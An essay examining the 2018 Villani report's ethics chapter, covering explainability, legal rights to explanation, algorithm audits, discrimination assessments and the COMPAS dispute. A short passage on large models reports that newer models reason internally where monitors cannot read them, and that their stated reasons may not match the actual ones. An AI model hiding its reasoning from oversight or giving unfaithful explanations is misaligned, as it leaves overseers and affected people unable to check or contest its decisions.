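# The Villani report on AI ethics: explainability, audits and a national ethics committee

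## The 2018 report and its chapter on ethics

The Villani report is a French government report of March 2018 on how France and Europe should develop and govern artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it concerns industry, research and jobs. In the chapter on ethics, Cédric Villani and his team called for research into systems whose decisions people can understand, audits of algorithms, assessments of discriminatory effects, ethics teaching for engineers, and a national ethics committee for digital technology and AI.

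Villani is a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in his discipline, in 2010. He directed the Institut Henri Poincaré, a mathematics institute in Paris, from 2009 to 2017, then represented Essonne, south of Paris, in the National Assembly until 2022.

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned the report, and the mission ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, as the report is titled in English, lists six people who worked with Villani. Marc Schoenauer was a senior researcher at Inria, the national institute for computer science. Yann Bonnet, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin came from the French Digital Council, which advises the government, and Bertrand Rondepierre was an engineer at the defence procurement agency. Ten others assisted them. The team visited ten cities abroad, from Palo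 Alto to Haifa, heard hundreds of experts and collected contributions online from thousands of members of the public. Villani was also first vice-president of OPECST, parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices. According to its minutes (OPECST, 2017), he was due to brief fellow parliamentarians on 7 December 2017 about his progress. He presented the finished report at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018.

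The report's six parts cover an economic policy for data, public research, employment, ecology, ethics, and inclusion and diversity. The ethics chapter is Part 5, pages 112 to 130. It reads like the work of policy staff and engineers, with a great deal of procedure and little moral philosophy.

In defining ethics, Villani writes that debates about AI have borrowed its vocabulary because they concern the space between what AI makes possible and what the law permits, and are meant to settle what is appropriate there. A recommendation algorithm that shows people only what they already agree with falls in that space, because engineers can build it and no law forbids it, but whether they should is still open to question.

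This notion of ethics is modest and slightly unstable. It takes the law as given, yet several of the chapter's proposals would change the law to prohibit conduct that is now merely inappropriate. In practice, Villani treats ethics as a way for society to work out what to legislate next. The risk is that companies could offer voluntary charters where there should be legal obligations. He notes that the large AI firms were founding ethics think tanks around their own technology, but he does not pursue the point.

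### The principles

Villani announces five principles but lists six, the last of which is more an appeal than a principle. The first is transparency, by which he means that outsiders should be able to observe, understand and audit autonomous systems. He also calls for massive investment in research on explaining these systems, because even specialists often cannot give an ordinary person the reasons for a system's decision (the black box problem).

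His second principle is the most original of the set. He argues that existing rights protect individuals when they should protect groups. The French Data Protection Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cover personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable individual. Machine learning looks for patterns across large numbers of people, and what it finds can affect a whole group. Suppose a delivery company ranks districts by expected profit, using totals with no names in them, and stops serving the poorest. The company may hold no file on a resident, and if it does, she will find nothing wrong in it. Villani similarly writes that the statistics used to direct police patrols or Amazon couriers to certain areas can have discriminatory consequences. He draws on the work of Helen Nissenbaum, who treats data as a contextual object, meaning that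 one item may carry information about several people at once. Individuals can often find out what happens to their data and sometimes object, but they cannot prescribe or forbid particular uses, short of giving up the service.

Villani therefore calls for collective rights over data, but he does not specify who would hold such a right or what its holder could demand. His one concrete proposal is to change the class action that France had recently created for breaches of data protection law. Associations could already sue to end a breach, and he wanted them to be able to win compensation as well. That would help people whom a company had wronged under existing law, but it would do little for the resident in the unserved district, who has no breach to sue over.

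The third principle is that organisations which deploy AI systems remain legally responsible for the damage these cause. Villani considers that the 1978 Act and the GDPR had laid the basis for this, but that the terms were still to be defined. Later in the chapter he adds that it must always be possible to assign responsibility to a human being by a procedure fixed in advance. These two requirements can give different answers about who is responsible. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan because of a score it bought from a supplier, the bank is the organisation that deployed the system, but the human being might be the loan officer or the engineer who designed the score. Villani lists the possibilities, from the person who takes the decision to the creator of the algorithm, and recommends studying them, but does not choose one.

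Legislation cannot do everything, partly because law takes much longer to write than code. Villani therefore argues that the researchers, engineers and developers who build the technology have a duty to know what harm their systems may do and to actively try to limit it. The argument is sound within limits, but it places the heaviest moral demand where no one can enforce it, and it assumes that engineers have some say over what their employers ask them to build.

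He also wants a diverse and inclusive forum in which society can decide democratically which forms of AI are appropriate. The national ethics committee is his main instrument for this. He closes by calling for technology, and AI in particular, to become a political matter. For this he looks to the "Chamber of the Future", which President Emmanuel Macron had announced as part of a reform of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, the assembly that represents employers, unions and associations. Villani evidently thought that France needed both a committee to give reasoned opinions and a chamber where people with opposed interests could argue over what AI is for.

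The report makes two further proposals about the state's use of force. It says that people affected by predictive policing, which uses algorithms to forecast where crimes will occur or who will be involved, should know their rights to an effective remedy and to an explanation. It also says that an observatory should monitor the spread of lethal autonomous weapons, as others do for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

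### The law in 2018

Villani reminds his readers that the Data Protection Act of 1978 already barred courts and other bodies from taking a decision with legal consequences for someone solely on the basis of automated processing that profiles the person or assesses aspects of their personality. The act also gave people the right to know and challenge the information and logic behind the processing when somebody uses the result against them. Parliament extended these rules in 2004.

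Villani finds their substance again in Article 22 of the GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018, two months after his report. The article protects people from any decision that rests solely on automated processing, such as profiling, and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is still allowed if a contract requires it, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still insist on human intervention and contest the outcome.

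The bar on automated decisions covers only those made "solely" by machine, which is probably the most serious weakness in the legal protection Villani inherited. In his example, a judge has a score that marks a prisoner as dangerous. Villani observes that it is far easier for her to follow the score than to go through the file and decide to free the prisoner, because she will have to defend departing from the recommendation. If she follows it, a human being has signed the decision, so on a literal reading the bar does not apply, although the score may have settled the matter. Villani also notes that algorithms do not tire, whereas judges sometimes free fewer prisoners at the end of the day than in the morning. He recommends that society ask whether there are areas in which machines should never replace human judgement, fallible as it is, and protect those areas at once, but he does not name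 them.

According to Villani, France's courts, police and immigration services had not gone beyond experiments. His example of a working system came from Australia, where in 2013 the customs and border service installed IBM software that compared passenger records with intelligence files and social media to estimate the terrorist threat posed by foreign travellers.

In 2016 the Law for a Digital Republic gave the CNIL, the French data protection authority, the task of examining the ethical and social questions that digital technology raises. The CNIL held public debates, workshops and meetings, and on 15 December 2017, during Villani's mission, it published the results in a report on algorithms and AI entitled *How can humans keep the upper hand?* Villani calls that report outstanding. His praise makes the case for a new committee a little harder, since a public body already had the mandate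 and, in his own judgement, was carrying it out well. His only answer is that ethics had become significant enough in the AI debate to need a dedicated institution. One could also argue, though Villani does not, that a regulator with the power to punish companies is poorly suited to hosting open-ended moral discussion.

### Villani on the risks of AI

In the chapter on ethics, Villani briefly sets aside what he calls "purely speculative considerations" about existential threats to humanity and turns to the everyday algorithms that organise news feeds, guide purchases and plan exercise routines. He credits Kate Crawford and Cathy O'Neil, two US-based critics of data-driven systems, among others, with pointing out that people are not equal before these algorithms, which influence access to information, culture, jobs and credit.

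Villani gives no argument for the word "speculative", but the report's introduction suggests where it comes from. There he groups the omnipotence of AI, the "myth of Singularity" (runaway growth in machine intelligence) and transhumanism as narratives that prominent figures in the industry had promoted, and he complains that California dominates the way Europeans think about technology. He objects largely to who promotes these narratives. That is a reason for suspicion, but it has no bearing on whether the threats are real, and the harm that a biased credit score does today is no evidence either way about larger harms later. The choice did shape the chapter. Apart from the passages on weapons, its tools mostly presuppose someone subject to a decision, such as a job or loan applicant, who can ask for reasons or complain of unequal treatment.

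Villani's later remarks are similar. At a debate in 2024, according to the news site ActuIA, he called global inequality and the ecological crisis more pressing concerns than AI. Claustres's *L'IA aidera les humains à réparer la planète* presents him as hopeful that AI will help humans repair the planet, provided they really want to. In what appears to be the same piece, in CDSCOPE, the magazine of the public investment institution Caisse des Dépôts, he describes ChatGPT as simply a mathematical function, without consciousness or will, and calls the political or philosophical vision of the heads of the big American technology companies a nightmare.

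Villani returned to the point about will in July 2026, in a conversation with a younger mathematician, Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, for Regards' *L’IA rend fou*. He said that a program does not think. It doesn't want, seek or desire anything, and it remains a formula. He was objecting to verbs such as "think" because they imply intentions, not predicting how dangerous AI can become. A formula with no desires can still do damage, as his own 2018 chapter shows. In the same conversation he raised different dangers, including an arms race in cybersecurity in which attackers and defenders both spend more just to keep their positions, punishing working hours for programmers, and the loss of the pleasure of understanding things for oneself. Pillaud-Vivien put more weight on slow changes such as cognitive dependence and the concentration of power.

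The subject reached Villani's own profession in September 2026, when 25 winners of the Fields Medal issued a declaration a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the declaration concerns a "severe misalignment", meaning a gap between the technology industry and mathematics rather than the usual AI safety sense of a system whose goals differ from those of its makers. The medallists accused OpenAI of scientific parasitism and plunder in its run of solved problems, according to *L’IA menace la pratique scientifique, déplorent des milliers de mathématiciens* (Manach, 2026). Le Fil IA's summary of that article, published under the same title (2026), lists Villani among the signatories, but AI agents wrote the summary and no human read it before publication. He probably signed,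 but the claim needs a better source.

Villani's remarks a few weeks later on Public Sénat, the Senate's television channel, are better documented. Dufeigneux (2026), in *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd’hui Cedric Villani*, reports that he warned of the "replacement" of mathematicians by AI and acknowledged a certain naivety in the scientific world. He had made a similar admission in the foreword to the 2018 report, where he wrote that in the 1990s he, like many of his peers, had deeply underestimated AI. Both admissions concern what AI can do and how it affects research, not catastrophic risk. According to *Cédric Villani, le poète de la mathématique*, Public Sénat's page for the same broadcast, he once believed that politicians above all needed better scientific information to decide well, but he now puts courage first.

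## Explainability and the black box problem

Villani uses the term "black box" for a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without properly understanding how it gets from one to the other. In traditional programming, somebody writes the rules by hand. If a bank's program refuses a loan to anyone below a set monthly income, the programmer can say which rule produced a refusal. A deep neural network has no such rules and instead learns from examples by adjusting numbers called weights. Villani counts hundreds of thousands or even millions of them (GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had 175 billion). To tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, the network combines thousands of pixel values with all those weights, and nobody can usefully follow the calculation to its end.

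Hand-written models are not always explainable, although Villani calls them explainable "by definition". Early expert systems ran on rules that people had written, yet they became so complicated that users could not follow them, as Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) note in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, a study from the engineering school Télécom Paris. Research on explaining AI began with these systems in the 1970s.

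Villani diagnoses the problem in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first diagnosis is that the calculation is too large to follow, which favors smaller models. The second is that the problem lies less in the model than in the failure to describe its result intelligibly and identify the features of the case that mattered most. If so, a bank could keep its network and add a good description. He also applies the second diagnosis to older techniques such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. But a single small tree is easy to read, so the difficulty of reading a forest of five hundred seems to come mostly from its size.

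Where the English edition of the Villani report has "accountability", the French original nearly always has *explicabilité*, meaning explainability. The section headed "Supporting Research into Accountability" therefore calls for research into explaining AI, not into who answers for its mistakes. The exception is a passage on trade secrets, where Villani wrote *obtenir des comptes*, roughly "to call to account". The English edition also translates *explicables par construction*, explainable by construction, as "explained in terms of their structure", which loses the difference between a model that people can read and one that somebody has to explain to them.

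### One refused loan, explained four ways

Suppose Claire asks a bank for €12,000. The bank uses a scorecard and lends to anyone with at least five points. It gives two points for an income above €1,800 a month, two for three years in the same job, three for debt repayments below 30% of income, and one for a year without a missed payment. Claire earns €2,000 a month, has been in her job for two years, repays €640 a month on other debts and has missed no payments. She gets three points, so the bank refuses her. Because the model is readable by design, she can check the sum and see that another year in the job, or €41 less in monthly repayments, would have got her the loan.

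Now suppose the bank uses a deep network, which puts Claire's chance of default at 14%, above the bank's limit of 10%. A second program changes her details one at a time and runs each version through the network. With repayments of €560, the estimate falls to 9%, so the bank writes to Claire that her debts were too high. That is a post-hoc explanation, and it may be true. But the program may also have shown that a different postcode would lower the estimate to 8%, in which case the bank chose which result to put in the letter.

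The bank could instead disclose its code. Claire would receive a few hundred lines for training a network and multiplying tables of numbers, and perhaps the weights. With both, an expert could rerun her case, but neither contains a reason that she could read. Beaudouin and colleagues think source code adds little to most explanations, though they expect investigators to demand it after a serious accident.

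None of this settles whether the bank was right to refuse her. A scorecard that took off four points for being a woman would be easy to understand but indefensible. To justify the refusal, the bank would need, for example, evidence that people with her level of debt default far more often than others and that no fairer test would predict default as well.

### The argument from justification

Villani's moral case for explainability is that an autonomous system's decisions are difficult to justify if nobody can explain them. He finds it inconceivable to accept decisions that cannot be justified in matters as important to a person's life as credit, employment, housing, justice and health. Explainability is therefore a condition of using AI to decide such matters. He also predicts that the public will not accept AI in the long run without explainability, but that is a claim about public opinion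 and could be true even if the moral argument failed.

The argument has a gap, because what is "difficult" to justify in the first premise becomes impossible to justify in the second. Whether one can close the gap depends on whether anything besides an explanation can justify a decision, and testing is the obvious candidate. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. A bank might likewise show that its network predicts defaults better than its loan officers do, and equally well for men and women, without explaining individual refusals.

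One reply is that tests can mislead. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which refers to the equipment and not the patient's condition. Hospitals tend to use portable machines on patients too ill to move, so a network that relies on the word could pass a test in one hospital and then make errors in the next. Someone who knows what the network relies on can anticipate those errors.

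Another reply is that a test shows how often a system is right, while Claire wants to know whether it is right about her. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It requires more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of files (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error, and the overall accuracy rate does not show which ones. Still, Claire could catch a typing error by seeing the data the bank holds on her, so this is a better argument for access to the inputs than for an explanation. An explanation would also tell her which inputs counted, so that she could argue that one of them should not have.

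The first premise is therefore strongest for justice, because courts have a duty to give reasons to the people before them. Villani puts health on the same list, although the premise is weakest there, since most patients would presumably prefer the more accurate diagnosis to the better explained one.

Villani's second premise is stricter than ordinary practice. Employers often reject applicants without explanation, and the law intervenes mainly when somebody suspects a forbidden reason. Until 2017, French universities drew lots for places on some oversubscribed courses. One can defend a lottery as fair, even though nobody could tell a rejected student why another applicant got the place instead. Still, the public outcry over the lottery suggests that many people share Villani's intuition.

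People also explain themselves badly. The judges who free fewer prisoners late in the day would hardly give the hour as their reason, and it seems unfair to hold a machine to a higher standard. Part of the answer is that whoever gives a reason implicitly promises to apply the same rule next time. Beaudouin and colleagues list this as a cost because it constrains the bank, but it also protects the next applicant. A loan officer's stated reason may bind her even if it poorly describes how she decided, and a lawyer can question her about it. A bank can make the same promise on behalf of its network, but it can keep the promise only if the stated reason governs what the network does.

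### Faithfulness, accuracy and cost

Rudin doubts that post-hoc explanations can meet that condition. She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, and the bank would no longer need the original. If the explanation agrees with the network in 90% of cases, an applicant cannot tell whether her case is among the other 10%.

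An explanatory model can also match the original model's predictions for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race and attribute a defendant's high score to his being black, although the original never used race. Heat maps that show which parts of an image a network uses have a similar weakness. Rudin prints two for the same photograph, one as evidence for a Siberian husky and one for a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same.

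An explanation can leave a great deal out and still be true, so "must be wrong" goes too far. The network would have approved Claire at €560, and anyone with access can check this by running it. Rudin's narrower objection to such counterfactuals is that they do not help a decision-maker who has information that is not in the database. If Claire has just signed a contract for a better-paid job, the loan officer cannot tell from the letter how much that should count.

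Rudin's remedy is to use readable models from the start, and here she contradicts Villani, who writes that their performance is generally worse than that of deep learning. She calls the necessary trade-off a myth, particularly for structured data, the kind that fits into a table with meaningful columns such as age or income. One method she favours, CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

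share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to offset its penalty. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

That comparison is limited evidence about deep networks, because COMPAS is not one. Rudin says that experts designed it and that people could read it if its owner published it. The result shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate. Her better evidence comes from studies in which standard machine learning did no better than readable models at predicting reoffending, and from her work on New York's electricity grid. In the grid work, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data, but reading the results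 let the team correct the data and improve its predictions significantly. She accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images.

This undermines the tension Villani sees between explanation and performance in the case he cares about most. He remarks that explaining matters little for a photograph and much more for a loan. Deep networks easily outperform readable models on photographs, but a loan file is a table, where they have no such clear advantage. At least for credit, then, requiring explanations probably sacrifices little accuracy. The argument is weaker for medical scans and job applications written in prose. Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists or, more mildly, obliging organisations to report how well readable models perform. Even the milder rule would have given French regulators something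 to enforce, unlike a call for research.

Explanations have other costs. Beaudouin and colleagues count seven, including design work, storing decision records, lost trade secrets and slower innovation, and argue that an explanation is socially useful only when its total benefits exceed its total costs. Explanations can also conflict with crime prevention and privacy. A criminal who knew how a bank detects money laundering could avoid detection. A passport gate that keeps no record of a traveller's face protects her privacy, but nobody can tell her why it turned her away.

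As a general rule, though, cost-benefit analysis conflicts with Villani's argument. If a court owes a prisoner reasons, it owes them even when the archive is expensive. The two positions are compatible if costs affect how detailed an explanation is, but not whether the person gets one. The Télécom Paris example concerns a bank's compliance costs, and part of that work took place in a research chair that La Banque Postale and the card-payment group Cartes Bancaires helped to set up.

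### DARPA's programme and French funding

Villani's model for research was the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA had called for proposals in August 2016. Villani wanted France to invest in the same three lines of work: more explainable models, more intelligible user interfaces, and the psychology of satisfactory explanations. Gunning and Aha describe the programme's aims in much the same terms in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*.

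Villani counted 13 projects and guessed at a budget of several tens of millions of euros. His only firm figure was €5.2 million over three years for eight researchers at Oregon State University. The university announced the grant as $6.5 million, roughly the same sum, and its *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* later put it at $7.1 million over four years.

The programme ended in 2021. Its managers had first assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which they illustrated with a chart. Rudin pointed out that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's later manager, labels the chart "notional". By the end, the managers had evidence that explanation can improve performance. One technique, which checked whether an image classifier used the right evidence, raised its accuracy on a set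 of bird pictures from 82.3% to 85.0%.

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies. Turek reports that they preferred systems that gave explanations, but this is weak evidence that explanations are valuable, since people may like an unfaithful explanation just as much. More usefully, he also reports that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough, that they helped more when the AI was wrong, and that the effort of interpreting them could worsen performance.

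*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants played a small StarCraft II game alongside AI helpers. Participants understood the helpers better and played better with them once they had explanations, and the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations. At Oregon State University, participants found markedly more flaws in an AI system when investigators gave them a structured way of using the tools. The psychology team originally aimed to produce a computational model of explanation but produced descriptive models instead. The managers concluded that there was no universal solution because different users need different explanations.

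DARPA's intended users were people who work with AI, such as intelligence analysts and drone operators. Villani's argument concerns people affected by a system's decisions, and he seems not to have noticed the difference. A drone operator only needs to learn when to distrust the software, but Claire also needs grounds to contest a refusal.

France does not appear to have created a single programme on DARPA's model. From 2019 it funded four interdisciplinary AI institutes, another of Villani's proposals. The one in Toulouse, ANITI, worked on explainable and certifiable AI. In 2021 the state launched Confiance.ai, a programme of about €45 million. Manufacturers and research institutes in the programme worked on trustworthy AI for critical systems such as aircraft, and there too the explanations were mainly for engineers.

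### Legal rights to an explanation

The courts have done more for people affected by algorithmic decisions. On 12 June 2018, less than three months after the report, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, ruled on the bill that adapted French law to the GDPR. It accepted that public bodies may make individual decisions by algorithm alone, but set conditions. The body must be able to explain to the person, intelligibly and in detail, how the system handled their case. The Council therefore held that no public body may rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation.

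The ruling comes close to writing Villani's conclusion into constitutional law, but only for the state, so it does not apply to Claire's bank. A network whose weights stay fixed after training does not revise its own rules, so the ban does not clearly apply to it, though the duty to explain in detail may.

In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles that it actually applied. A complex formula is not enough, but the company might meet the requirement by telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.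 If the company pleads trade secrecy, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The Court ruled that disclosure alone was not enough, and left room for counterfactuals like the one in Claire's letter. Rudin had complained that nobody knew whether the GDPR required explanations to be faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" suggest that it does, so a bank that mentioned the debts but not the postcode would be taking a risk.

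Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by covering decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, so a loan officer's signature no longer exempts a decision from the rules. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include credit scoring and recruitment but not private renting, so much of the housing market is not covered.

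It is unclear when people can start to use this right. The Act originally set the date as 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments that, in Raposo's view, mainly allowed more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). Mills reports that the deadline for most systems on the list is now 2 December 2027 (*EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so on a literal reading it may already apply. But it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and the rules for deciding that are in the same chapter as those duties. Claire would be unwise to rely on it before December 2027.

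### Explaining large models

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has become a large field since 2018, but two leading teams no longer have complete explanation as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced that they were moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into ordinary text is going better, and Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that do this, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

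This research is for developers who want to catch misbehaviour, but it bears on Claire's case because a bank could now have a language model assess her file and write her a fluent letter of reasons at almost no cost. Lindsey reports a growing concern that models carry out more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The letter could therefore be clear but have little to do with the actual reasons for the refusal, so a four-line scorecard would serve her better.

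## Audits of algorithms and discrimination impact assessments

An explanation of one decision often does not reveal discrimination. Claire's letter could be accurate even if the bank refuses more women than men with the same finances, because the pattern appears only when somebody compares many applicants. Villani proposed two ways to make that comparison. In an audit, outsiders examine a system, usually once it is in use. A discrimination impact assessment (DIA) is done by the system's own makers, who examine its likely effects before it is used.

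French law forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex. It also forbids indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without objective justification. For example, an employer who requires guards to be 1.80 metres tall excludes most women. To justify the rule, the employer must show that it is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim.

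### The audit scheme

Villani wanted a body of official experts who could examine an algorithm's documents and databases and test it by any means they thought necessary. Their certified findings would count as evidence in court. Regulators and judges could call on them during investigations, and the Defender of Rights, the independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, could refer cases to them.

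He argued that what outsiders can observe of an algorithm is often not enough to prove a case. This is too pessimistic for discrimination, because French civil law divides the burden of proof. A complainant must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then show that it had objective reasons. The Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* describes a medical centre that turned away a patient on subsidised health cover. The Defender's staff confirmed the practice with test calls. The centre called it an error, but the Defender found enough evidence to presume discrimination. According to the same report, the Court of Cassation has applied this burden of proof to group actions, and a law of April 2025 allowed more associations to bring them.

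Certified experts would therefore matter most at the next stage, when a company offers a justification that only its internal records can confirm. Villani lists obstacles to checking those records, including trade secrets, intellectual property, personal data and the secrecy of some state activities. He wants an intermediary between what is secret and what people may legitimately know. An expert could, for instance, read a bank's customer files and tell the court only whether the bank's justification holds. This seems workable for companies, but it is more awkward when the state is the defendant, because the state would both appoint the experts and keep the secrets.

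Villani also wanted associations and journalists to carry out audits. His model was ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom with five full-time specialists, and he doubted that any French organisation had similar resources. He suggested paying for legal and engineering help, secure access to data and support for reverse-engineering. Members of the public could also use their right to retrieve their data from a platform and pass it to auditors.

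### Testing a recruitment site

For a recruitment site, Villani's test is to submit large numbers of CVs from men and women with the same careers, then compare the interviews and salaries they are offered. Suppose auditors send 1,000 men's CVs and 1,000 matching women's CVs. The site invites 300 of the men and 240 of the women to interview, or 30% and 24%. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditors divide it by its standard error, using the overall invitation rate of 27%:

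z = (0.30 − 0.24) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × 2/1,000) ≈ 3.0

If the site treated men and women alike, a gap this large would turn up in about one test in 400. The auditors can run a more sensitive test by comparing the two candidates in each pair. For example, the site might have invited both candidates in 200 pairs, only the man in 100 and only the woman in 40. Under equal treatment, the 140 pairs with different outcomes should split about evenly, and a split of 100 to 40 gives a z-score of about 5.

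The auditors have established this without reading the source code, but they don't know the cause. The site may have learned from employers who preferred men, or an engineer may have set a filter badly. They also don't know whether their invented applicants resemble the real ones. If the site does badly only on CVs for warehouse jobs, a test that used mostly accountants' CVs would miss the problem.

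If the CVs in each pair differ only in the candidate's sex, the test detects direct discrimination, which is very hard to justify, but it can miss indirect discrimination completely. Villani does not discuss this problem. Suppose the site rejects anyone with a career gap of more than a year, and 20% of real female applicants have such a gap but only 5% of male applicants do. Each invented woman has the same gaps as her male counterpart, so the site passes. Villani says the CVs should be representative of the people the site targets, but then the women's CVs would have more gaps than the men's, and the pairs would no longer match. Auditors therefore need two tests, one on matched pairs and one on realistic applicants, and the employer's justification matters mainly in the second.

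He also suggested requiring the provider to open a test interface for huge numbers of artificial users. That would make audits cheap, but the provider would know which applications were tests and could treat them differently, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests. Auditors would therefore be wise to send some CVs through the ordinary form as well.

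### Audits since 2018

France has created part of what Villani asked for. PEReN, a government unit of data scientists set up in 2020, helps regulators such as the CNIL and the competition authority analyse digital platforms. It has the skills he had in mind, but it cannot punish companies and its findings have no special status in court. In early 2025 the government announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and its security, which brings together PEReN, the cybersecurity agency, Inria and the national testing laboratory. INESIA focuses more on the safety and reliability of AI models than on complaints from job applicants.

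EU law goes further for the largest platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo an independent audit every year. These companies choose and pay their own auditors, which is a weakness. The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, including discrimination. An ordinary bank or recruitment site is too small for these rules. Article 77 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, comes closest to Villani's scheme. If a system's documentation does not settle whether it has violated people's rights, bodies such as the Defender of Rights can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests.

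The most prominent audit so far came from Global Witness, a campaigning non-profit, which ran experiments with job adverts on Facebook in six countries, including France, without access to the code. KVIA, an American television station, reports that Facebook showed adverts for mechanics mainly to men and adverts for preschool teachers mainly to women. Global Witness brought the French case with two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. On 10 October 2025 the Defender of Rights found indirect discrimination based on sex.

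The experiments could not show why the adverts reached the audiences they did. Facebook may have predicted that women would click less often on mechanics' jobs. Other advertisers may also have paid more to reach women, which would push cheap job adverts towards men. This second mechanism can operate without any prejudice in the data, although Villani writes that biased algorithms only reproduce prejudice already in their data.

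A complainant may not need to prove what caused the discrimination. In a parallel case in February 2025, KVIA reports, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. Putting the burden of proof on the company addresses secrecy better than sending in experts, since a company that withholds its code risks losing the case. But this approach depends on enforcement, and the Defender can recommend changes but cannot impose a fine. Kumararajah writes in *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that Meta had three months to outline corrective measures. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that Meta rejected the ruling.

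### The discrimination impact assessment

An audit of this kind comes after women have already missed the adverts. Villani designed the discrimination impact assessment (DIA) to catch such problems earlier, and modelled it on the privacy impact assessment (PIA) in European data protection law. In a PIA, an organisation assesses how its use of personal data could affect people's rights, corrects what it can and keeps records to show an inspector. Villani liked that companies no longer had to wait for prior authorisation.

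European data protection authorities already required a privacy impact assessment (PIA) where data processing carried a risk of discrimination or exclusion. Villani thought discrimination deserved a separate assessment, the discrimination impact assessment (DIA), which would force AI's creators to consider the social consequences of their algorithms. He proposed that France and other EU countries fund DIA tools similar to the free software that the CNIL, France's data protection authority, offered to guide beginners through a PIA.

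Villani does not say what a discrimination impact assessment (DIA) should contain. For the recruitment site, a useful DIA would list the groups at risk, estimate from past applications how often the system would invite members of each, and give reasons for any gap the makers chose to accept.

Estimating those rates is easy for men and women but much harder for ethnic groups. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, and France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity and discrimination may not classify people by ethnic origin or race. Developers might have to use birthplace or nationality instead, which are poor substitutes. The AI Act helps a little by allowing makers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Villani report does not mention the problem, although its main example of a discriminatory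 algorithm concerns race.

### COMPAS and conflicting measures of fairness

That example is COMPAS, the American reoffending score. In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. Villani calls the algorithm racist and says it kept black prisoners in detention who would probably not have reoffended. However, ProPublica's figures do not measure how many people judges detained because of their scores.

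Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, about 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct, but they measured different things.

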